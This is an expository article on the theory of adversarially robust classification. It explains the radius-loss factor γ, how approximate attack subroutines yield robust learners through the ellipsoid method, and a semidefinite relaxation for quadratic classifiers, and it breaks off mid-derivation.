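# The Loss of Perturbation Radius in Efficient Robust Learning

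## What robust learning promises, and what a loss of radius means

Adversarially robust learning is the part of machine learning concerned with classifiers that must stay correct when an adversary makes small changes to the input. A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as "normal" or "abnormal" to a medical image. Neural networks label ordinary test images with high accuracy, but a change too slight for a person to notice can often flip the label. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, mentions imperceptible noise in photographs and small stickers on traffic signs that fool self-driving cars. In these cases the adversary acts at test time, after training. The training examples are clean, unlike in data poisoning, where the attacker tampers with them.

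Practitioners mostly defend their models with adversarial training, which means searching for harmful perturbations of each training example and fitting the model to those as well. This works to a degree, but an attack that nobody tried during training may still succeed. Learning theorists therefore look for algorithms that run in reasonable time and provably turn labelled examples into a classifier that withstands every perturbation up to a stated size r. For some kinds of classifier, the best known algorithms guarantee robustness only up to a smaller size, r/γ, even when a classifier that withstands perturbations of size r exists for the data. The number γ measures the loss of perturbation radius.

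### Perturbations and robust error

An input is a list x of n real numbers, such as the brightness values of n pixels, with a label y of −1 or +1. The adversary replaces x by x + z, where the size of z, measured by a chosen norm, is at most r. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of z is its largest coordinate in absolute value, so the adversary may change every pixel at once, each by up to r. Under the ℓ2 norm, size is Euclidean length, so a large change in one coordinate leaves less room for changes in the others. Mathematicians call the set of points within r of x a ball in both cases, although the ℓ∞ ball is shaped like a cube.

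In high dimensions, the same radius r allows much larger perturbations under the ℓ∞ norm than under the ℓ2 norm. A handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels has n = 784 coordinates, so a corner of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around it lies at Euclidean distance 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the digit. If a classifier answers by the sign of the average of all 784 coordinates, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size r can shift that average by r, while an ℓ2 perturbation of size r can shift it by at most r/28. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly notes that when a model relies on many weak features, an ℓ∞ perturbation can push all of them in the harmful direction at once.

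Robust error counts the test points at which some allowed perturbation leads to a wrong answer. If test points (x, y) come from a distribution D, the robust error of a classifier f at radius r is

err_r(f) = Pr[ there is a z with ‖z‖ ≤ r and f(x + z) ≠ y ].

At r = 0 this is the ordinary error. It never decreases as r grows, because a larger ball contains every perturbation that a smaller one does.

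A point x adds to the robust error of f if f is wrong at x, or if f is right at x but gives a different answer somewhere within distance r. The boundary volume of f is the probability that a random point lies within r of a point that f labels differently. Robust error is therefore at most ordinary error plus boundary volume. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) uses this inequality to turn bounds on ordinary error and boundary volume into a bound on robust error. Small boundary volume alone does not guarantee small robust error, because a classifier that always answers +1 has zero boundary volume however often it is wrong.

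The formula compares f(x + z) with y, the label of the unperturbed point. Some definitions compare f(x + z) with f(x) instead, so an adversarial example is any perturbation that changes the classifier's output. Others compare it with the true label at the perturbed point. These definitions can disagree when the data are noisy or when r is so large that true labels change inside the ball. They agree when some classifier has zero robust error at r and f is correct at x, as in most of the results about γ.

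### Learning from samples

The standard model of learning from data is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A learner receives m independent samples from an unknown distribution D and outputs a classifier. For small ε and η, the classifier must have error at most ε with probability at least 1 − η, which allows for the chance that the samples are unrepresentative. This guarantee must hold for every D.

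The learner is compared with a class F of classifiers. Halfspaces, or linear classifiers, label x by the sign of w·x + b, that is, by which side of a hyperplane x lies on. Polynomial threshold functions (PTFs) label x by the sign of a polynomial in its coordinates. PTFs of degree 1 are halfspaces, and those of degree 2 are quadratic classifiers. The usual measure of a class's richness is its VC dimension Δ, the size of the largest set of points that its members can label in every possible way. It is n + 1 for halfspaces in n dimensions and of order n^d for PTFs of degree d. In ordinary PAC learning, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to Δ.

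A learner is efficient, or runs in polynomial time, if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the relevant quantities, such as the dimension n and the number of samples. Trying every weight vector on a fine grid is not efficient, because the size of the grid grows exponentially with n.

Results also depend on the assumptions made about D. In the realizable setting, some member of F has zero robust error at r. In the agnostic setting, there may be no such member, and the learner's error must be close to that of the best member. Agnostic guarantees are more useful with noisy data, but much harder to achieve in polynomial time.

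A proper learner must output a member of F. An improper learner may output anything, for example a majority vote among many members. In ordinary learning, the restriction to F barely increases the number of samples needed, because the member of F with the fewest training mistakes is a good enough choice. But for robust learning, Montasser's thesis gives a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn, however many samples it gets, even in the realizable setting. The construction starts from a set of points so far apart that the balls around them do not overlap. Each classifier in the class outputs +1 almost everywhere, but outputs −1 at a few spots of its own inside some of the balls. The samples are all labeled +1, and the learner can't tell from them which classifiers output −1 near points it has not yet seen. A proper learner must pick one of these classifiers, and will often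 pick one that makes robust errors on those points. An improper learner could output +1 everywhere and make no robust errors.

### The definition with a radius factor

Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, gave the loss of radius its formal definition. Let F be the class of PTFs of some fixed degree on n coordinates, with VC dimension Δ, and let γ be at least 1. An algorithm γ-approximately robustly learns F if the following holds for every distribution D and all positive ε, r and η:

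> Suppose F contains a classifier f\* with err_r(f\*) = 0. Then, given m samples from D, where m is polynomial in Δ, 1/ε and 1/η, the algorithm with probability at least 1 − η runs in time polynomial in m and outputs a classifier f in F with err_{r/γ}(f) ≤ ε.

The class F is γ-approximately robustly learnable if such an algorithm exists. The radius r at which f\* is perfect is the tested radius, and r/γ is the guaranteed radius. When γ = 1, the two are equal, so no radius is lost.

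This definition is realizable, so it requires nothing of the algorithm when every member of F has nonzero robust error at r. It is also proper, because f must come from F. Proving that a class cannot be learned with small γ in this sense therefore does not rule out an improper learner that does better.

The same γ must work for every distribution, every r and every ε, but it may depend on the dimension. It does for quadratic classifiers, where Awasthi and colleagues achieve γ of order √log n, compared with γ = 1 for halfspaces. They measure perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm but note that an analogous definition works for any ℓp norm.

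The guarantee is a lower limit on quality, so the output may be robust at the full r on a particular data set, but there is no proof that it will be. As γ grows without limit, the guaranteed radius shrinks towards zero, leaving little more than ordinary PAC learning. The definition thus ranges from full robustness to plain accuracy, and the interesting question for a given class is how small γ can be while the algorithm stays efficient.

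If a member of F separates the data robustly at r, the output is safe at r/γ. An engineer who needs the output to be safe at r therefore needs data that is robustly separable at γr. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the engineer wants safety at 0.03, and the best efficient learner has γ = 3. Then some member of F must classify the data perfectly under perturbations of 0.09.

That requirement can be impossible to meet. If two data points with opposite labels are a distance s apart, their balls of radius s/2 touch, and no classifier can label every point in both balls correctly. A safety requirement at radius r therefore calls for a gap of more than 2γr between the classes, whereas a lossless learner could work with a gap only slightly larger than 2r. If the classes are closer than 2γr, the theorem gives no guarantee, even if a good classifier at radius r exists.

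### An example in one dimension

Suppose the data consist of two points on a line, −1 with label −1 and +1 with label +1, each with probability one half. Each classifier has a threshold t and outputs +1 at or to the right of t and −1 to the left. Any threshold between the two points gives zero ordinary error.

At r = 0.8, the adversary can move the left point as far right as −0.2 and the right point as far left as 0.2. Only a threshold within 0.2 of zero classifies both correctly wherever the adversary moves them. Such thresholds exist, so the data are realizable at this radius.

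A learner with γ = 2 guarantees robustness at radius 0.4. Perturbations of that size can move the points to −0.6 and 0.6. Since each point carries half the probability, any ε below one half requires zero error, so the learner may return any threshold within 0.6 of zero. If it returns 0.5, the classifier makes no errors at radius 0.4, but at radius 0.8 the adversary can move the right point to 0.2, on the wrong side of the threshold, and the robust error rises to one half. The acceptable thresholds fill an interval of length 1.2 at the guaranteed radius and 0.4 at the full radius r, so two thirds of the thresholds this learner may return would fail at r.

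The backward reading is more restrictive. Guaranteeing robustness at radius 0.8 with γ = 2 requires data separable at radius 1.6. These two points are only 2 apart, so no threshold is robust on them at radius 1 or more. A γ = 2 guarantee can therefore cover only radii below 0.5 on these points, although the threshold at zero is robust at every radius below 1.

In one dimension, a learner can avoid this loss of radius by finding the gap between the classes and putting the threshold in the middle, which gives γ = 1. A similar but more complicated method works for halfspaces in any number of dimensions. It fails for quadratic classifiers, because even checking how far a given quadratic boundary lies from a given point in the ℓ∞ norm is computationally hard.

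### Three ways to write the same loss

Authors state the loss of radius in different ways. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, use a shrinkage ν: the competitor has to be robust at r, and the learner at (1 − ν)r. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, start from the learner's radius and hold the competitor to a radius larger by a factor of 1 + τ, where τ is the tolerance. The conversion is

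γ = 1/(1 − ν) = 1 + τ.

| Radius factor γ | Shrinkage ν | Tolerance τ | Guaranteed radius if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| 1.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| 1.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 9 | 0.08 |

ν and τ are nearly equal when the loss is small but diverge when it is large, because ν stays below 1 while τ has no upper limit.

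The original papers use conflicting notation. Ashtiani and colleagues write γ for the tolerance, so their γ = 0.1 is a radius factor of 1.1, and their r is the learner's radius, at which the guarantee holds. Diakonikolas and colleagues write γ for the perturbation size itself. Awasthi and colleagues write δ for it, which in learning theory usually means the probability of failure. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) defines the tolerance as an added distance a instead of a multiple. For balls of radius s, the competitor's radius is then s + a, and the radius factor is 1 + a/s, which depends on s. From here on, r is the tested radius, γ is the radius factor and r/γ is the guaranteed radius, whatever letters the source uses.

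The conversion applies only to the radii. A tolerance result and a γ-approximate result with the same factor may still differ in whether the learner is proper, whether the data may be noisy, and whether the theorem bounds running time or only the number of samples.

Ashtiani and colleagues point out that people rarely know precisely which perturbations should leave a label unchanged, so the exact r is somewhat arbitrary. On that view, a factor of γ = 1.1 is hardly a loss. A factor that grows with the dimension is harder to dismiss, because it eventually exceeds any fixed margin of uncertainty about r.

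### Radius, error, running time and assumptions

A learner can compromise by tolerating a smaller perturbation radius, accepting higher error, running longer or relying on stronger assumptions about the data. Most known algorithms make more than one of these compromises.

Another way to relax the goal is to allow a robust error of up to α times the best achievable, plus ε. In the example with two points on the line, suppose the right-hand point appears with the wrong label with probability 0.1, and each point appears with its correct label with probability 0.45. No threshold is then perfect, and the best robust error at r = 0.8 is 0.1. The definition with γ gives no guarantee here because its premise fails. A learner with error factor α = 1.1 would still guarantee a robust error of at most 0.11 + ε.

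Halfspaces show why such concessions come up. Exact agnostic competition, with the full radius and no error factor, is intractable for halfspaces under ℓp perturbations with p ≥ 2. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore relax both requirements at once and ask for

err_{(1−ν)r}(f) ≤ α · OPT_r + ε,

where OPT_r is the smallest robust error of any halfspace at r. Even then their algorithm pays in running time. With the data scaled to lie in a ball of radius 1, and with ν = 0.1 and α = 1.1, the time is polynomial in n for any fixed r, but for ℓ2 perturbations it carries a factor that is exponential in 1/r². Running time is here the price of handling noise, on top of small payments in radius and error.

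Assumptions about the data can prevent any loss of radius. Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, assume that the inputs follow a log-concave distribution, one of a family of single-peaked distributions that includes the Gaussians. Lange and colleagues assume Gaussian inputs and compete with a much broader class, all classifiers whose boundary volume at each radius r is at most Kr for some constant K. The classifier they output has boundary volume of order Kr at the same r, so γ = 1. Their result requires the Gaussian assumption and a running time whose exponent grows with K and 1/ε, and its bound has an unspecified constant in front of Kr, which allows more error.

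The γ-approximate definition already includes the strong assumption of realizability. This makes a loss of radius under that definition more significant, because the learner cannot keep the full radius in polynomial time even when the data are guaranteed to be perfectly separable.

### Why more data does not restore the radius

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) distinguishes four possible reasons why classifiers are fragile: no robust classifier exists, identifying one takes too much training data, the data suffice but the computation is intractable, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The loss measured by γ is computational. Its definition assumes that a robust classifier exists, and results on sample size rule out a lack of data as the cause.

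Learning from a finite list of candidate classifiers can require few samples but too much computation. Suppose one classifier on the list has small robust error at r. Bubeck and colleagues prove that a learner can choose the candidate with the smallest robust error on the training data and do nearly as well, once the number of samples exceeds a multiple of the logarithm of the list's length. Squaring the length of the list therefore only doubles the number of samples needed, but it squares the time needed to check the candidates one by one. In n dimensions a useful list tends to have exponentially many entries, so this search is impractical even though the number of samples needed remains manageable.

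For infinite classes, the best general bound on the number of samples could be exponential in the VC dimension until 2026. That year, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved that on the order of (Δ + log(1/η))/ε samples are enough in the realizable setting. This holds at the full radius and for any kind of perturbation set. Ordinary PAC learning needs the same number, up to a constant factor. Hanneke and Shaeiri also match the ordinary rate in the agnostic setting.

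Both methods are improper. They draw many random subsamples of the training data, run robust empirical risk minimization on each, and combine the resulting classifiers by vote. Robust empirical risk minimization finds the member of F that misclassifies the fewest training points when each point undergoes its worst allowed perturbation. The two proofs assume this step can be carried out but don't specify how, and all the computational difficulty lies there. Montasser remarks that an efficient implementation of the step for a given class and perturbation set yields an efficient robust learner in the realizable setting. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) gives such an implementation for halfspaces, solving the realizable problem in polynomial time at the full radius for all ℓp perturbations and many others.

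A learner with γ = 2 that receives ten times as many examples will become more accurate at r/2 but will still have no guarantee at r. In the definition, a larger m allows a smaller ε but does not change γ.

Robust learning can still require more samples than ordinary learning on particular distributions. Bubeck and colleagues cite a result of Schmidt and others about two well-separated Gaussian clouds in n dimensions. A single example is enough to tell the clouds apart with good ordinary accuracy, but robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations of constant size requires on the order of √n examples. A number of examples proportional to n is enough for robustness in this case, by the method of Bubeck and colleagues.

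A learner can also give up radius to save samples. Bubeck and colleagues do this when the unknown distribution belongs to a continuous family, which they replace with a finite list of representatives. If each point of the true distribution lies within distance s of its counterpart in a representative, a classifier that is robust at r for the representative is robust at r − s for the true distribution. A coarser list is shorter and needs fewer samples but loses more radius, with γ = r/(r − s). A learner with more data can choose a finer list and bring γ back towards 1.

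The computational loss cannot be avoided in this way, because it comes from the learner having to decide, for each candidate classifier and each training point, whether some perturbation of size at most r changes the classifier's output. For a halfspace under ℓ∞ perturbations, this takes one pass over the coordinates. The adversary does best by shifting every coordinate by r in the direction that moves the point toward the hyperplane, so the learner only has to check whether that shift crosses it. For a quadratic classifier, the coordinates interact, so the best direction for one depends on the choices made for the others, and the problem is NP-hard.

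## How an approximate attack becomes a robust learner

A learner can find a robust classifier by checking each candidate only approximately. Awasthi and colleagues prove this for polynomial threshold functions in general. If an efficient attack subroutine overshoots the allowed radius by a factor of at most γ, then an efficient learner exists that loses the same factor γ in radius. The learner searches for the coefficients of a polynomial and uses the attack to decide which candidates to reject.

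### An attack that can also certify

Suppose the classifier sgn(f) gives the answer y at a point x. An adversary wants a perturbation z that makes g(z) = −y·f(x + z) positive. For fixed x, g is a polynomial in z of the same degree as f, so attacking the classifier means maximizing a polynomial over the ball of radius r. Awasthi and colleagues ask for an optimizer that finds a ẑ with

g(ẑ) ≥ max over ‖z‖ ≤ r of g(z), and ‖ẑ‖ ≤ γr.

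So ẑ must achieve at least as high a value as the best point in the ball, but it may lie outside the ball. Approximation algorithms usually stay inside the ball and accept a lower value, which doesn't work here because only the sign of g matters and a lower value can change it. Suppose g(z) = q(z) − 5 and the maximum of q in the ball is 6. Then the maximum of g is 1, so an adversarial example exists. An algorithm that reaches only half the maximum of q gets g = 3 − 5 = −2 and misses it.

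One run of the stronger optimizer either finds an adversarial example within γr of x or certifies that none exists within r (Proposition 4.1 in the paper). If g(ẑ) is positive, x + ẑ is such an example. If g(ẑ) is negative, g is negative throughout the ball of radius r, so the ball contains no adversarial example. When the nearest adversarial example lies between r and γr, either outcome is possible, and both are correct. The published proof omits the case g(ẑ) = 0. Under the convention sgn(0) = +1, the attack has then succeeded if y = −1, and the certificate holds if y = +1.

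The attacks used in adversarial training mostly lack this second half. When a gradient-based search finds nothing, a harmful perturbation may still exist.

### What the class must allow

Awasthi and colleagues call a class F of PTFs γ-factor admissible if it meets three conditions:

1. If sgn(f) and sgn(g) are in F, so is sgn(af + bg + c) for all real numbers a, b and c.
2. If sgn(g(x)) is in F, so is sgn(g(x + b)) for every fixed vector b.
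3. A polynomial-time optimizer of the kind just described exists for the polynomials g with sgn(g) in F. It may be randomized.

The first condition lets the learner mix candidates without leaving the class. The second lets it re-center a polynomial on a training point, so the optimizer can treat the perturbation as the variable.

For any fixed d, the class of all PTFs of degree at most d meets conditions 1 and 2. Homogeneous polynomials, whose terms all have the same degree, fail condition 2 because shifting x² by 1 gives x² + 2x + 1, which is not homogeneous. This is an obstacle beyond degree 2, since the known approximation algorithms for higher degrees are mostly for homogeneous polynomials. Awasthi and colleagues leave those degrees open. For degree 2, their factor of √log n comes from a semidefinite relaxation.

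Their main theorem (Theorem 5.2) is that every γ-factor admissible class is γ-approximately robustly learnable. It also holds for any ℓp norm in which such an optimizer exists.

### Robust training as a convex program

A polynomial of degree at most d in n variables has (n + d choose d) coefficients. For images of 784 pixels, a linear classifier has 785 coefficients and a quadratic one has 308,505. The value g(x) is a sum of monomials such as x₁x₂, weighted by the coefficients, so at a fixed x it is linear in the coefficients even if g is nonlinear in x.

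Given training examples (x_i, y_i), the learner looks for a polynomial g and one extra number s_i per example such that

y_i g(x_i) > s_i, and

s_i ≥ y_i (g(x_i) − g(x_i + z)) for every z with ‖z‖ ≤ r.

The score of example i is y_i g(x_i), which is positive when g classifies the example correctly. The second line makes s_i an upper bound on how far a perturbation can lower the score, and the first requires the score to exceed that bound. Together they ensure that y_i g(x_i + z) > 0 for every allowed z, so g has zero robust training error at radius r.

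For each fixed z, the second line is a linear inequality in the unknowns, so its solutions form a half-space. There are infinitely many choices of z, but any intersection of half-spaces is convex, so the learner must solve a convex problem with too many constraints to list. In their version for halfspaces, Montasser and colleagues omit the s_i and require y_i g(x_i + z) > 0 directly, which describes the same set of classifiers.

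### The ellipsoid method with an imperfect attack

The ellipsoid method can solve such a problem without listing the constraints. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains the solutions and tests its center. If the center violates a constraint, the method discards the half of the ellipsoid that the constraint rules out, encloses the remaining half in a new ellipsoid of smaller volume, and tests again. It needs only a separation oracle, a subroutine that either accepts a candidate or returns a constraint the candidate violates.

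Awasthi and colleagues build the oracle from the attack. Each round starts with a candidate polynomial g and numbers s_1, …, s_m, and goes as follows:

1. Check y_i g(x_i) > s_i for every training example. If one of these inequalities fails, cut along it and start the next round.
2. Otherwise, for each i, run the attack on the polynomial y_i(g(x_i) − g(x_i + z)), at radius r/γ rather than r.
3. If the attack returns a ẑ at which this polynomial exceeds s_i, cut along the constraint for that ẑ.
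4. If this happens for no i, stop and output g.

The factor γ enters at step 2. An attack called at r/γ may return perturbations of size up to γ · r/γ = r, so every ẑ in step 3 has size at most r, and its constraint belongs to the original program. But when the loop stops, the attack has certified only that no perturbation of size up to r/γ lowers a score by more than s_i. The output therefore has zero robust training error at r/γ.

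A classifier f\* that is robust at r satisfies every constraint with ‖z‖ ≤ r, so it lies on the kept side of every cut. This guarantee would fail if the learner called the attack at r. In the earlier example with points at −1 and +1 on a line, suppose r = 0.8 and the attack has γ = 2. If the learner calls the attack at 0.8, it may return a perturbation of size 1.6 that moves the right-hand point to −0.6. The resulting cut would require the label +1 at −0.6 and exclude the threshold at zero, even though that threshold is robust at 0.8. If the learner instead calls the attack at r/γ = 0.4, perturbations have size at most 0.8, and no cut excludes the threshold at zero.

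The argument works only if f\* satisfies every constraint. A single mislabeled training example can leave the program with no solution, and choosing which examples to drop is not a convex problem.

An approximate attack does not lengthen the search. *Fault Tolerant Max-Cut* (2021), which applies the ellipsoid method to a graph problem, explains why: an approximate oracle can be wrong only on the last call, when it accepts a candidate that an exact oracle would reject. Every earlier call produces a valid separating hyperplane.

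A randomized attack may miss a violation that it should have found, but it cannot cause a false cut, because the learner can check the size of ẑ and compute the scores. With m examples and at most T rounds, the learner makes at most mT calls, so Awasthi and colleagues allow each call a failure probability of η/(mT). The attack's running time grows only logarithmically with mT/η, so the extra reliability adds little running time.

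Any perturbation of size at most r that violates a constraint gives a valid cut, no matter which attack found it. A fast heuristic could therefore supply most of the cuts, and the learner would need the slower, guaranteed attack only when the heuristic finds nothing.

### Strict inequalities and scale

The proof assumes that T is polynomial. Awasthi and colleagues do not derive a bound, and Dutta's *Learning under Adversarial Resilience* (2020) repeats the argument without adding one. *Randomized k-server in polynomial time* (2026) gives the standard form of the ellipsoid method, which searches for a convex set inside a ball of radius R. In time polynomial in the dimension, log R and log(1/ε), the method either finds a point within ε of the set or encloses the set in an ellipsoid of tiny volume.

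The program above doesn't quite fit this form. Any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, so no ball contains all solutions. Replacing the strict inequality with ≥ doesn't work, because the zero polynomial with every s_i = 0 would then satisfy every constraint.

A standard fix is to require y_i g(x_i) ≥ s_i + 1, which excludes the zero polynomial. f\* can still meet this requirement after being shifted and scaled. Since sgn(0) = +1, f\* might equal zero somewhere in the ball around a positive example, but adding a small enough positive constant makes its sign strictly correct on all the balls. Multiplying by a large number then gives it a margin well above 1. Polynomials with slightly different coefficients therefore also work, so the set of solutions contains a small ball, and the ellipsoid cannot shrink below that ball's volume.

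The number of rounds then depends on the logarithm of the factor by which f\* was scaled up. This number is polynomial if the data and f\* can be written with polynomially many bits, as is usually assumed in optimization, but the argument gives no bound in m and n alone for arbitrary real numbers. Montasser and colleagues state this dependence explicitly for halfspaces, where their method makes on the order of n²b calls to the oracle and b bounds the number of bits in the data and the solutions. Ordinary, non-robust training of halfspaces by linear programming also depends on b.

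### From training points to new points

So far the learner has a polynomial that is robust at r/γ on the training examples. To extend this to new points, Awasthi and colleagues use the adversarial VC dimension, which Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) define in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*. The corrupted version of a classifier f gives f's answer at x if that answer is the same throughout the ball around x. Otherwise it outputs a special symbol that always counts as wrong. The ordinary error of the corrupted version equals the robust error of f, so standard VC arguments apply. The adversarial VC dimension is the size of the largest labeled set on which the corrupted classifiers produce every pattern of right and wrong answers.

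For PTFs, Awasthi and colleagues take this dimension to be at most the ordinary VC dimension Δ. With probability at least 1 − η, the robust error and the robust training error then differ, for all members of F at once, by at most

2√(2Δ log m / m) + √(log(1/η) / (2m)).

At radius r/γ, where the training error is zero, this bounds the robust error of the output. The proof sets m to order (Δ + log(1/η))/ε² to make that error at most ε. The bound as printed would require an extra logarithmic factor in m, as in the theorem of Cullina and colleagues, but a sharper technique called chaining removes it. For 784 pixels, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the formula gives about 79,000 examples for linear classifiers and 31 million for quadratic ones, before multiplying by an unspecified constant.

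This step holds for halfspaces because Cullina and colleagues prove that their adversarial VC dimension under bounded ℓp perturbations is exactly n + 1. It has a gap for PTFs of higher degree. Awasthi and colleagues treat a PTF as a halfspace in the space of monomials, but the halfspace theorem assumes that every point has the same convex, symmetric set of perturbations, translated to that point. The map to monomials breaks this assumption. For example, it sends the interval from x − r to x + r on a line to an arc of the parabola (t, t²), and the shape of the arc changes with x. Cullina and colleagues also construct classes of VC dimension 1 whose adversarial VC dimension is arbitrarily large, so the two dimensions need not agree in general.

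It seems possible to close the gap with a larger sample. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that a proper learner exists whenever the class and the family of regions where its members are not robust both have finite VC dimension. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) bounds dimensions of this sort by writing "there is a perturbation that causes an error" as a formula over the real numbers and then eliminating the quantifier. The method gives a loose bound, of order n³ for halfspaces. For PTFs of any fixed degree, the bound is still polynomial in n, which is enough for γ-approximate learning.

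Montasser's bagging method avoids the adversarial VC dimension, and the loop above can serve as its training step. The number of runs is on the order of the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with the roles of points and classifiers swapped. For PTFs, the dual VC dimension is at most the number of coefficients. The runs are independent and can be done in parallel. But a vote among PTFs is usually not a PTF, so this learner does not meet the definition.

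### Linear classifiers lose nothing

For a linear classifier sgn(w·x + b), the worst ℓ∞ shift of coordinate j lowers the score by r|w_j|, so

min over ‖z‖∞ ≤ r of y(w·(x + z) + b) = y(w·x + b) − r‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Take w = (3, −1), b = −1 and the point (0.8, 0.4) with label +1. The score is 1 and ‖w‖₁ = 4. At r = 0.2 the worst perturbation moves the point to (0.6, 0.6) and lowers the score to 0.2, so the answer stands. The point is safe at every radius below 0.25.

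This attack finds the exact maximum without leaving the ball, so γ = 1. The other two conditions also hold, because sums and shifts of linear functions are linear. The theorem therefore gives a learner for halfspaces that keeps the full radius.

In this case the learner can even do without the ellipsoid method. The infinitely many constraints for one example collapse into y_i(w·x_i + b) > r‖w‖₁. Introducing a variable u_j for each weight, with −u_j ≤ w_j ≤ u_j, and rescaling turns the whole problem into a linear program:

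y_i(w·x_i + b) ≥ r(u_1 + … + u_n) + 1 for every i.

It has 2n + 1 variables and m + 2n constraints, and any standard solver will handle it.

### Why the method fails for neural networks

The certificate from the attack does not depend on how the parameters enter the classifier's formula, and Awasthi and colleagues give a version of it for two-layer networks with ReLU units, which compute max(0, t). The learner's cuts, however, are valid because the score at a fixed input is linear in the coefficients. This argument does not extend to networks, because their scores are not linear in the weights.

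The guarantee that the learner never cuts off a robust classifier fails for a network with one input and two hidden units. Let f(x) = max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x) − ½, and let the training points be −1 and 1 with label +1, and 0 with label −1. The weights (1, −1) give f(x) = |x| − ½, which is robust on all three points at every radius below ½. Swapping the hidden units gives the weights (−1, 1) and the same function. Halfway between them are the weights (0, 0), for which f is −½ everywhere and wrong on two of the three points. The learner should reject (0, 0), but any straight cut that removes it also removes at least one of the two robust networks.

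For this reason, Awasthi and colleagues list finding a provably robust learner for two-layer networks as an open problem. If the first layer is fixed, the score is linear in the output weights and the cuts are valid again, but the attack must still search for perturbations that pass through that layer.

Using a different hidden unit can also restore convexity. If each unit applies a quadratic function to a weighted sum of the inputs, the network computes a quadratic polynomial in x, and the learner can search over that polynomial's coefficients instead of the weights. *Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024) turns adversarial training of networks with polynomial units into a convex program and proves that the two problems have the same optimal value. The exact solver is practical only for small problems, but retraining just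 the last two layers of a deep image classifier with these convex programs greatly improved its robust accuracy.

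## Quadratic classifiers: a learner that loses a factor of √log n

To learn quadratic classifiers, the ellipsoid loop needs an attack subroutine for polynomials of degree 2. Once the learner has re-centered the polynomial on a training point, the attack has to maximize

g(z) = Σ A_ij z_i z_j + Σ b_i z_i + c

over the cube in which every |z_i| is at most r. Here A is a symmetric n × n matrix, b is a vector and c is a number. Exact maximization is NP-hard. For a suitable A, it amounts to splitting the vertices of a graph into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

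Standard methods solve the problem over a Euclidean ball to any accuracy in polynomial time. Without a linear term, the problem is to find the largest eigenvalue of A, and with one, it is the trust-region problem. The theorem for converting attacks into learners holds for every ℓp norm, so quadratic classifiers lose no radius under ℓ2 perturbations.

The Euclidean attack also gives a crude attack for the cube. The cube fits inside the ball of radius r√n, so the maximum over that ball is at least the maximum over the cube. But the best point in the ball may have its entire length, r√n, in one coordinate, so this attack has γ = √n, which is 28 for an image of 784 pixels. Awasthi and colleagues reduce this factor to order √log n.

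### Replacing numbers with vectors

Their algorithm first solves an easier problem, in which each number z_i becomes a vector u_i of length at most r and each product z_i z_j becomes the inner product u_i·u_j. The linear term contains no products, so they add a unit vector u_0 to play the part of the number 1 and replace z_i there with u_i·u_0. The relaxed problem is to maximize

Σ A_ij (u_i·u_j) + Σ b_i (u_i·u_0) + c

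subject to ‖u_i‖ ≤ r for i = 1, …, n, and ‖u_0‖ = 1.

Any point z in the cube gives a solution u_i = z_i u_0 to the relaxed problem with value g(z). The optimum V of the relaxed problem is therefore at least the maximum of g over the cube. If V is negative, the cube contains no adversarial example.

The relaxed problem depends only on the inner products, which form a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The objective and the constraints are linear in the matrix's entries, so the problem is a semidefinite program, which the ellipsoid method solves in polynomial time up to a small additive error. For 784 pixels, the matrix has 785 rows and 308,505 distinct entries, one for each coefficient of g.

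A small example shows how V can exceed the true maximum. Let r = 1 and

q(z) = −(z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃).

This polynomial is large when the coordinates have opposite signs, but two of any three nonzero numbers must share a sign. Its maximum over the cube is 1, for example at (1, 1, −1). V can be larger if we replace the coordinates with unit vectors and their products with inner products. Three unit vectors in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, have inner products of −½, which gives V = 1.5.

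If g = q − 1.2, the maximum of g is −0.2, so the classifier is robust at r = 1. But V is 0.3, so the relaxation fails to certify it. If g = q − 1.6, V is −0.1 and the relaxation certifies the classifier.

The certificate is easy to check by hand in this case, because

q(z) = ½(z₁² + z₂² + z₃²) − ½(z₁ + z₂ + z₃)²,

and the first term is at most 1.5 in the cube while the second only subtracts. Semidefinite duality gives a certificate of this form for every quadratic. It consists of a number t and nonnegative numbers λ_i such that g(z) ≤ t + Σ λ_i z_i² for all z. Within the cube, g is then at most t + r² Σ λ_i, and the best bound of this kind equals V.

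### Rounding the vectors to a perturbation

When V is positive, the attack has to turn the vectors back into a perturbation. It splits each u_i into a part along u_0, with signed length μ_i = u_i·u_0, and a remainder w_i orthogonal to u_0. Then it draws a vector ζ of independent standard Gaussian numbers and sets

ẑ_i = μ_i + w_i·ζ.

Each ẑ_i is a Gaussian with mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i = ‖w_i‖. The coordinates are correlated because they share the same ζ, and the average of (w_i·ζ)(w_j·ζ) is w_i·w_j. The cross terms average to zero, so

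E[ẑ_i ẑ_j] = μ_i μ_j + w_i·w_j = u_i·u_j,

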